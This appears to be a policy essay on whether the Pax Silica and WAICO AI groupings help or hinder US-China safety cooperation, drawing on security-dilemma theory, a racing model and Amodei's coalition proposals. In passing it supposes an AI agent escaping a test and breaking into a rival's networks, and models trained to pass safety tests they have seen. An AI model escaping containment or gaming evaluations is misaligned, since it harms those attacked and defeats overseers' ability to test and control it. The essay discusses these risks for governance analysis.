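# Do AI Alliances Help or Hinder Global Cooperation on AI Safety?

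## The rival AI groupings, and what safety cooperation means

The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), have each formed a group with other states. The American group, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 and deals with AI supply chains, covering minerals, energy, chips and data centres. China's is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Diplomats and researchers disagree over whether such groups make the two powers more or less likely to work together on catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from AI through loss of control, biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Critics say the groups harden the rivalry and push other states towards competing standards. Defenders argue that a rival bargains seriously and keeps its word only when it faces a cohesive coalition.

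Much of the argument depends on the kind of group. A coalition is any group of states acting together on AI, whether closed or open to rivals. A bloc is a coalition whose members share a technology among themselves, withhold it from a rival, and admit newcomers based on political alignment. An open club admits any state that meets published conditions. Those conditions and the steps for meeting them are its accession path.

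### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The State Department leads the initiative through Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound that manufacturers refine into silicon for chips (The Korea Times, 2025).

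The text in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) is about trade and investment. Its closest reference to AI safety is a line on "trustworthy systems". The signatories encourage partnerships across eight layers of technology, from energy and minerals refining through chips and networks to the most advanced AI models and the applications that run on them. They "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to all eight layers. They also "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce each country's own rules against outside control of sensitive technology. The text has no budget, secretariat, penalty for members that do nothing, or clause on how other states might join.

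States still joined quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India signed on 20 February as the tenth member, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). The largest group joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, where the European Commission signed for the EU. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine new parties there, including Germany and Kazakhstan, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) gives ten, based on the list the State Department published a day later. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August. Jeffrey Bean of ORF America, another think tank, gives 24 countries plus the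 EU and Taiwan in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The difference is Taiwan, which endorsed the declaration's principles in January but, as the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes, has not signed it.

At the June summit 35 governments also signed a separate Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Signing it does not make a state a member of Pax Silica. Bahrain's ambassador signed, but Bahrain remains outside the group, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports. The statement covers joint research on energy and minerals, wider access to computing power, easier flows of venture capital, and the possible joint export of AI technology. In the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "support" policies that advance innovation and "aim to" champion a pro-growth regulatory environment. Nothing obliges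 the 35 governments to act on the statement, but they have endorsed light regulation as a shared preference, which matters for any later attempt at common safety rules.

The most recent document is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints in full. Its ten signatories are the first ten members of Pax Silica. The EU and the other parties that joined in June did not sign. The signatories declare a common understanding that sensitive technology and critical infrastructure need protecting. Sensitive technology means goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer to "hostile actors" would give them a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power and communications networks. The declaration does not name China. The signatories also resolve to set up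 working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs, and AI security and resilience. (American texts now use "super intelligence" where others use "AI", following an executive order of September 2026.) Three days after the signing, the groups were still proposals, and delegates had discussed what the groups might deliver in the next six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency WAM.

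None of these three documents obliges a signatory to do anything. Bean records the complaint that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and he finds few tangible results so far: a training scheme with Stanford University, a pilot project for ports and customs in Panama, and plans for an industrial park in the Philippines. He still thinks it is the best-placed group for the job, provided that partners begin to see benefits. Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that, on the day of the San Francisco signing, the US Commerce Department released a separate, binding rule to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced American AI chips through data centres in third countries. Such a rule applies to the chips whether or not their host country has signed anything.

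It is disputed whether this makes Pax Silica a bloc. The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI* quotes the State Department calling it a "positive-sum partnership" that was not about isolating others. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, responded to the San Francisco Declaration by objecting to "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings". By the definitions above, the group has most of the features of a bloc. Members describe themselves as "aligned partners", they plan to share technology among themselves, and their declarations include no accession path. However, technology is withheld from China mainly through American rules, and the members have promised only to value cooperation in enforcing their own export rules. It is a loose bloc that could tighten if the working groups produce results.

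### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows that Brazil was also a founder. The number of signatories later rose to 38. In November, China became the first to ratify the agreement, through the standing committee of its legislature, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

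WAICO has the firmer legal basis of the two. It rests on a treaty that states must accept under their own law. The Chinese government is the depositary, which keeps the treaty and the record of who has joined. It is unclear when the treaty takes effect for everyone. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November 2026 for both the agreement and the Russian government's decision to accept it, but that date may apply only to Russia.

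Its founders want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", and they pledge consultation, shared benefit and respect for the UN Charter. According to Клерк.ру, they plan to exchange experience and technology, align national strategies, run joint research and teaching projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine. China says it will focus on building capacity in the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Safety is a stated aim, but none of these activities is a safety mechanism.

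According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had launched in 2023. Guterres's presence gave WAICO some standing, although it is independent of the UN. The published accounts name only a handful of founders, and these do not include the United States or any other of Pax Silica's first ten members.

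Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings, though, and its president went to Shanghai to praise China's leadership. Indonesia, a founder of WAICO, has not joined Pax Silica, but Bean lists it among the countries that the second phase of the American ports project would cover. Here, "non-aligned" means states like these, which have committed to neither side or deal with both.

### What the groups are competing over

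Compute is the processing power of the chips used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and running it for millions of users takes many more. Governments that want to slow or monitor a rival often start with chips because they are physical objects that few companies can make, whereas data and ideas can cross a border unseen.

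The AI stack consists of the chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications needed to run AI. A country can buy all of these layers from one supplier or mix suppliers. The choice tends to last because a ministry that has built its services on one company's cloud and models will find it expensive to move them.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with enough compute can then run or modify the model, and can remove the developer's safeguards. The developer cannot recall copies or see how people use them. This appeals to governments that fear losing access to a foreign service, but it makes safety rules harder to enforce through a few large companies.

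Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Inside Pax Silica, the Abu Dhabi company G42 has offered a system that would use cryptographic tracking, instead of periodic audits, to show continuously where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 has a strong motive to offer this because its supply of chips depends on American goodwill. A rival that the United States already refuses to supply has no such motive, so any scheme for checking China, or for China to check the United States, would need a different incentive.

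### Four rungs of safety cooperation

Safety cooperation means joint work between rivals on catastrophic AI risk. People who say it is thriving and people who say it is dead often have different levels of cooperation in mind. It can be divided into four levels, ordered by how much one side must normally reveal to the other.

**Incident warning** is the least demanding form of cooperation. Suppose an AI agent escapes a test in one country and starts breaking into a rival's networks. The rival government sees hostile traffic from the first country and cannot tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. A warning resolves that uncertainty if it comes quickly and the recipient believes it. The sender has to disclose that something went wrong, roughly what the system is doing, and whom to call, but can keep the model, its code and its training methods secret. The disclosure is embarrassing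 and sometimes hints at a capability the other side did not know about. The United States and China discussed an emergency channel for such warnings in September 2026, but it was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

**Shared test methods** require each side to reveal more. The two sides exchange ways of finding out whether a model can, say, help a novice make a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack on its own. AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, do much of this work. Sharing a method shows a rival what one's experts look for and how good they are at finding it. Each side can still withhold its results, which would show what its best models can do. Sharing methods alone carries some risk, because a thorough test of weapons knowledge contains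 some of that knowledge, and a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to pass. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the two governments would use talks around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to share tests.

**Common standards** turn methods into requirements that both governments impose on their own developers. For example, both might bar the release of any model that scores above a certain level on a biological-weapons test until its safeguards pass a further test. Each government then has to show the other its domestic rules, including which companies and models they cover, and enough about how it applies them to be believed. Because no foreign inspectors enter laboratories, a standard is easier to sign but also easier to evade. A government that suspects evasion has little evidence beyond what the other side chooses to publish.

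**Verified limits** are the most demanding form of cooperation. The parties agree to cap something, such as the compute used to train one model, and each can check that the others comply. To confirm a cap on compute, an inspector would need to know how many advanced chips the other side has, where they are and what they have been computing, and have reason to believe that none are hidden. Military planners would regard much of that as targeting information, and companies would regard the rest as trade secrets. Verified limits would constrain a dangerous race most directly, but they require the disclosures that rivals have most reason to refuse.

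The ladder is not a timetable, and its order can fail in particular cases. A government might find it harder to admit to an accident in a secret military system than to hand over a test protocol. Still, the ladder fits the current situation fairly well. The talks that VOA describes concern incident warning, test methods and the misuse of AI, and VOA mentions no plan for common standards or verified limits. Neither grouping is on the ladder. Pax Silica's declarations contain no provision for safety work with a rival, and WAICO's announced programme has no warning channel or testing scheme.

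### Three questions in dispute

It is unclear whether blocs cause the hostility between the United States and China or only reflect it. Critics point to the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less secure. The simplest version of that account does not fit the order of events, because China proposed WAICO before the United States launched Pax Silica, and American limits on chip sales to China are older than either. The events of mid-November 2026 are consistent with both views. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration days before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Mao Ning objected to the declaration, but said at the same briefing that the two sides were in communication about the meeting. If the declaration had done serious damage, one might have expected China to put the meeting in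 doubt. Even if the meeting goes ahead, though, it may achieve less than it would have without the declaration.

Defenders of coalitions recommend negotiation from strength, which means building an advantage first and bargaining afterwards. In AI the advantage is usually a lead, the number of months by which one side's best models are ahead of the other's. A government that is falling behind might accept limits to stop the gap from growing, or refuse them because they would keep it in second place. The government in front may see no reason to limit itself while it is winning. Whether a lead brings agreement therefore depends on how rivals behave, and the Cold War offers the longest record of that.

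The last dispute concerns the states left outside. A safety rule that binds the United States, its partners and even China does little about a dangerous system built elsewhere on an open-weight model. Those who favour closed groups expect outsiders to join eventually because the groups have the best chips and models. The State Department has gone further and told states by letter to choose a side, though Kazakhstan has, for now, signed with both. Others worry that a state refused access, or pressed too hard, will build on whatever chips and models it can get and feel no obligation to follow rules it had no part in writing.

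## The case that blocs make safety cooperation harder

Critics make four independent claims about how an AI bloc can damage safety cooperation. A bloc can alarm its rival into arming, make the race to build powerful AI more reckless, leave dangerous systems where inspectors cannot see them, and weaken its own rules among states that did not help write them.

Several of the people involved have something to gain. Chinese officials and state media speak for a government that the American measures target, and Fudan University, in Shanghai, is a state institution. Dario Amodei, whose call for a coalition of democracies has drawn much of the criticism, runs Anthropic, an American company that competes with Chinese developers. These interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond the speaker's word, though they don't make anyone's argument wrong.

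### Defensive steps that look like threats

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is the best-known treatment of how states that only want to be safe end up alarming each other. Jervis argued that the severity of this dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence, because a state that expects the first blow to be decisive has a strong reason not to wait. The second is whether outsiders can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Building a fortress alarms few people because it cannot cross a border, but tanks are useful for both defence and invasion. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and outsiders cannot tell whether a measure is defensive or offensive.

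AI comes close to that worst case. A data centre can train one model to design medicines and another to break into power grids, and the two training runs look the same from outside. Some officials and company heads also believe that a lead of a few months could become a lasting advantage, so they see waiting as dangerous.

Chip denial and coalition-building then worsen the dilemma, even if neither side wants a conflict. The United States stops selling its best chips to China, citing their military uses. Because the same chips serve ordinary businesses, Chinese officials see an attempt to hold back their whole economy. They put money into domestic chips and look for leverage of their own, such as minerals. American officials see a rival slipping out of their control and gather allies to secure supplies, which Chinese officials see as encirclement.

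Blocs make safety cooperation harder because it depends on disclosure, and rivals can use what is disclosed against each other. If a Chinese laboratory shares the results of a cyberattack test with American experts, it also shows the US government how good Chinese models are, and so how well the chip limits are working. Impressive results would give Washington a reason to tighten the limits. In ETV Bharat's *Beijing Hits Back At Anthropic CEO's Call To Curb China's AI Development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety could look like if the United States also restricts China's access to advanced compute. She said both governments want to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over them.

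The exchange she was commenting on shows the problem. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development, which he said would require cooperation with China. In it he also called for the United States to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The Chinese replies focused on the restrictions and ignored the offer to cooperate, as the security dilemma predicts, although a state newspaper had other reasons to read the essay that way. The two governments still discussed an emergency channel later that month.

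The San Francisco Declaration partly meets Jervis's second condition. Protecting ports and power networks is about as defensive as AI policy gets. But Tseng reports that the signatories also called for coordinated efforts against economic coercion and "nonmarket" policies, a term American officials often use about China. Chinese officials had little reason to read the port clauses separately from the chip rule the Commerce Department released the same day.

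Defenders reply that the rivalry is older than the blocs. In 2017, five years before the first broad American limits on chip sales, the Chinese government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. It also restricts its own exports. In October 2025, two months before Pax Silica began, it announced wide controls on rare earths, metals that the chip industry needs, and then suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce. Beijing has also turned down limits where no AI bloc was involved. Khaleej Times' *China says Xi-Putin-Trump meeting in Shenzhen will promote global peace, stability* (2026) notes that China has rebuffed attempts to bring it into nuclear arms talks, on the grounds that Russia and the United States have much larger arsenals. A government that thinks it is behind in AI could make the same argument against AI limits, whatever alliances its rival has.

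Jervis's 1976 book gives defenders of blocs some support. It contrasts the spiral of mutual fear with a second pattern, in which one state does want to expand and interprets restraint as weakness. Reassurance calms the first situation but makes the second worse, and governments often cannot tell which one they are in. Much of the disagreement about AI blocs is over which pattern fits China or, for Chinese officials, the United States.

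China's response to the chip limits does not settle whether they make safety cooperation harder. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that by mid-2025, after more than two years of the limits, the Chinese government was pursuing self-sufficiency across the AI stack and had also begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risk. The limits had not ended Chinese interest in safety, but the body that China launched as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes did not appear to test frontier models itself. It could take part in international conversations without revealing much, so its existence is weak evidence of whether China would join more demanding forms of cooperation, where the chip limits make disclosure riskier.

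### Racing

A bloc may also change how much risk developers take in order to finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of such a race, which helps to separate the effects of a coalition. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
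- µ measures how much capability matters. When µ is high, skill decides the race. When it is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI is safe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

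In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams settle on the same level of safety, *s* = µ/(*en*), because none can gain by changing its own level alone. If µ is at least as large as *en*, they choose full safety and the chance of disaster is zero. Otherwise it is 1 − µ/(*en*).

If two teams with µ at 1 and enmity at 0.6 both begin at full safety, each can gain by cutting its safety slightly. Cutting from 1 to 0.99 raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, and winning instead of losing is worth 0.6 to it, so the gain is 0.006. The cut also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. Because the gain is larger, both teams cut. As they keep cutting, winning becomes worth less, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. They stop at a safety level of 0.83, where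 the gain from a further cut equals the loss. The chance of disaster is then about 17%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.70 at full safety to 0.58.

Now suppose there were three teams and two of them form a coalition and race as one, with µ still at 1.

| Situation | Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate teams | 3 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 44% |
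| Two merge, enmity unchanged | 2 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% |
| Two merge, enmity rises by half | 2 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 44% |
| Two merge, enmity at its maximum | 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% |

A coalition reduces danger by leaving fewer racers, but it can also increase danger by raising the enmity between them. In total, the danger depends only on the number of teams multiplied by the level of enmity. Going from three teams to two cuts that product by a third, so a 50% rise in enmity cancels the benefit, and any larger rise leaves everyone worse off than before the merger.

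Pax Silica looks poor by this measure. Most of its members have no company building the most advanced models, and the American companies that do are still racing one another. The group has removed few competitors from the race, if any, so it would do little to offset even a modest rise in enmity. In the model, enmity measures how much a team loses when another wins. A coalition that intends to isolate its rival until the rival stops competing increases that loss, while a believable promise to share the benefits would reduce it. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend merging teams and building trust between nations, and a joint project between the rivals would do both.

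Defenders can find support in another version of the model, in which every team knows every other team's capability. The leader always wins, and its safety level is its capability lead over the second team divided by enmity. With enmity at 0.6, a lead of 0.3 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.5. The second team would have to drop its own safety level to 0.2 to catch up, and would do no better than if it let the leader win. A lead of 0.6 would allow full safety. Chip denial that widens the lead could therefore make the leader more careful. But if the same policy raises enmity to 0.9, a lead of 0.6 supports a safety level of only 0.67.

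In the two-team example, the chance of disaster is 17% when nobody knows anyone's capability and 48% when everyone knows everyone's, averaged over the capability gaps that chance might produce. This is awkward for critics of blocs, who usually want more openness between rivals. If the result carries over to the real world, exchanging test results could make a race more dangerous unless it also reduced enmity. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

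These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of µ and the model assumes a single race with one winner and the same enmity between every pair of teams. The teams also cannot sign an agreement, which is the option that matters most here. The model does show that coalitions can either reduce or increase racing, depending on which of the two effects is larger.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group on AI risk, has a bleaker view. *The Hopium Wars* (2024) argues against the strategy that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, call the "entente", in which democracies scale up AI quickly and block their adversaries' access to chips. If the West does this, Tegmark argues, China is virtually certain to do the same, and both will cut corners. He calls the result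 a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either finishes. In his view, developers are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans) than to knowing how to control it. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a team can always achieve full safety by going slower. Tegmark thinks no team can do that yet, so for him a larger lead does not solve the problem.

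He proposes that each country set binding safety standards for its own AI industry out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any tool that met the standards, but could not deploy general intelligence until they gave quantitative guarantees that it was safe. Governments would compare and harmonise their rules later. The advantage is that the first step needs no treaty or trust.

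Tegmark's argument depends on how hard control is. Someone who thinks a developer could build and study such a system in a contained laboratory would not call the race suicidal. One reader replied that the real disagreement is whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule, and Amodei fears authoritarian rule much more than Tegmark does. Tegmark also offers little evidence about how Chinese leaders make decisions, so "virtually certain" is too strong.

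In a 2018 paper, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave argued that describing AI development as a race for advantage can be harmful whether or not the race is real, because it encourages developers to skimp on safety and makes dialogue harder. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argued that there was only thin evidence of China racing to build superintelligence, and that the claim had become an argument against regulation and cooperation. For example, when asked in September 2026 about calls to slow AI down, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ETV Bharat.

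The reply is that China is racing too. Its companies have built powerful models, and in September American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts at distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. Catching up in this way is competition, but it is not good evidence of a state programme to reach superintelligence first. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about motive may well hold even as the commercial race continues, and in the model commercial rivals skimp on safety as readily as states do.

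### Dangers outside the bloc

Jordan Ryan, a former UN assistant secretary-general who writes for the Toda Peace Institute, accepts Amodei's list of dangers in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) but questions whether a closed group could contain them. He argues that a pathogen designed with an AI model's help would spread regardless of alliances, and that an out-of-control AI system would threaten members and non-members alike. He notes that many developing countries are badly exposed because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their infrastructure has weak cyber defences and their economies depend on a few digital platforms.

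Verification widens the gap because inspectors need to see the places where the risk lies, but a coalition gives them access only where its members already trust one another. For an American-led group, the largest blind spot is China, which has the other main cluster of leading developers. Ryan contrasts this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

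On its own, this shows that a bloc is not enough, but not that it does harm. The United States and the Soviet Union checked limits on each other's missiles while each led a military alliance. Incomplete coverage is an argument against blocs only if a bloc makes the rest of the world harder to inspect, which limits on chip exports might do. A cap on computing power can work only if inspectors can count chips, and export limits give people a reason to hide them, whether by smuggling or by renting computing power through a third country. The longer the limits last, the more hidden chips an inspector may have to find.

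The other reply is that universal bodies can move slowly or achieve little. WAICO's own programme includes no testing scheme. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Ryan himself notes that a decade of talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons failed in 2001, but he takes this as a reason to start designing verification early. He wants the UN General Assembly to begin a process on frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. He also wants a body with support beyond any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. AI advances much faster than such negotiations usually do. Since most leading developers are American or Chinese, a deal between those two governments could cover much of the danger sooner. That weakens the case for starting with the UN, but also the case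 for a coalition that leaves China out.

### Rules that others wrote

Ryan also questions the legitimacy of a coalition's rules, because most of the states expected to comply would have no part in shaping them. A government that helps draft rules has usually won something in return and can defend the result at home, while one that receives a finished text has gained nothing it would lose by ignoring it. Ryan notes that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's proposal, as recipients of benefits the coalition might choose to give. He thinks this exclusion is especially damaging to democracies, whose standing as rule-makers depends on letting others help write the rules.

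Outsiders may also suspect that a safety rule serves the people who wrote it. Yao Xu and Guo Borui make this argument in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a reply to Amodei. They point out that Anthropic already pays for extensive testing, so compulsory tests would cost it little but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They also see his proposals as an attempt to repair the company's relations with the Trump administration. For example, he would ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use, although their danger crosses borders. In their view, his coalition ties technical standards to ideology.

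A rule isn't necessarily bad because a company would profit from it, and compulsory testing could be good for both Anthropic and everyone else. Yao and Guo make a stronger argument with an episode from June 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company, which could not easily separate users by jurisdiction, switched them off for all customers. They use the episode to show how moving close to a government can hurt a company. It also matters to a state deciding whether to join an American-led group, because customers in allied countries lost access too.

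Beijing's official position objects to blocs on grounds of legitimacy and sovereignty. In November 2026, a Bloomberg reporter asked whether the San Francisco Declaration would affect the Trump–Xi meeting. Mao Ning objected to "exclusive groupings" and called AI "a shared asset of humanity" that all parties should develop and govern together, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026). Her colleague Lin Jian had gone further in August, after Reuters saw a draft of the American letter telling states to choose a side. He said that every country may decide for itself whom to work with and that China opposes "bloc confrontation", as Sajid (2026) reports in *China says nations free to choose AI models*. *China's blueprint for global AI governance*, an essay in the party newspaper People's Daily, adds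 an argument about coverage. It lists loss of control over superintelligent systems among the risks that no country can solve alone, and accuses Pax Silica's founders of widening an "intelligence divide" between rich and poor countries.

China has an obvious interest in the principle that every state may choose its own AI supplier, because the United States is trying to shut China out as a supplier. Chinese officials also do not talk about openness for their own mineral exports. They mostly complain about being excluded from technology and markets, and in the November and August remarks neither Mao nor Lin proposed a safety measure that the American groupings had blocked.

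History only partly supports the idea that states keep the rules they help to write. The Soviet Union helped to draft the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, then breached it by running a large secret weapons programme. States also adopt rules they did not write. A small group of rich countries wrote the 1988 Basel accord on how much capital banks must hold, and more than 100 countries later adopted it, largely because banks and investors came to expect it. There would be less commercial pressure to adopt a rule on catastrophic AI risk, so states outside the bloc that wrote it would need some other reason to do so.

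Tegmark's plan has the same weakness. He expects that once the United States and China have adopted their own standards, they will strong-arm the rest of the world into following them. The exposed states Ryan describes would then have no more say in the rules than they would under a coalition of democracies.

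## The case for building the coalition first

Amodei agrees with his critics about much of the danger, but he disagrees with Tegmark and Ryan about what should come first. He thinks democracies should first work together to build a lead over China, because the lead would give developers time to make AI safe and give Beijing a reason to negotiate.

The case rests on five claims, and a reader can accept some without the others. A lead gives the coalition time for safety work. Shared control of chips gives it leverage. A cohesive group stops a rival from playing its members off against one another. A rival will sign and keep an agreement only if refusing would leave it worse off. Democracies, not authoritarian governments, should write the rules.

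### The proposals and who holds them

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mostly about the benefits of AI, first set out the "entente" strategy that Tegmark attacks. Once democracies were ahead in AI, they would use it to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to a growing group of countries that supported them. Amodei hoped that even their worst adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

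Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes that coalition members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, defend one another against AI-enabled attacks, and renounce AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit less aligned countries that met its standards. Amodei would ideally like the whole world to join, and he wants staying outside to become less and less attractive.

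Three months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed a slowdown in three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with checks on compliance. Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in that order, so he does not rule out talking to Beijing before the coalition is complete.

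The goal of a large lead predates Anthropic's call for it. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Amodei's September essay used nearly the same words. Tarun Chhabra made the same case in Senate testimony (Chhabra, 2025), but he is not an independent voice, because he moved from Sullivan's staff to Anthropic.

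Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later started an AI investment fund, made the bargaining argument most directly in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a lead of a year or two would leave a margin for safety that a month or two would not. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he argued, it should offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. The Trump administration also wants a lead and wants allies to use American AI, but it does not want to use the lead to slow down.

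### How a lead could buy time

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from early 2026, Amodei estimated that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors without human help. He wanted to slow authoritarian states by denying them chips, so that democracies could build more carefully and still finish first. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, estimates that American models are at least several months ahead. It estimates that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed the gaps in chip controls and stopped distillation. Without such a lead, the company expects developers on both sides to release models with less testing, and governments to avoid regulating for fear of falling behind.

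A lead also gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic says the model helped Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had reached that level first, the Chinese government could have used the same ability to break into American systems. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the example shows how a lead of a few months could matter even if the rival later catches up.

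A simple calculation shows how much time a lead can provide for safety work. Suppose the leader always wants to stay at least three months ahead, in case it has misjudged the gap. If the rival keeps its usual pace, the leader can delay its next models by the length of its lead minus three months. The table compares both ends of Anthropic's range with a seven-month lead, and shows what happens if the rival closes half the gap before the delay begins.

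| Lead | Time for safety work | Lead after the rival closes half the gap | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 21 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 7 months | 4 months | 3.5 months | 0.5 months |

The three-month reserve is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a smaller lead. Halving the lead therefore cuts the safety time by more than half. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk. In this example, only a 24-month lead provides even one extra year.

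It is realistic to assume that distillation closes half the gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Past trends suggest that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation lets Chinese developers close about half of it. On that estimate, ending distillation would bring the lead only to the lower end of Anthropic's range, and reaching 24 months would also require a wider gap in compute. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them.

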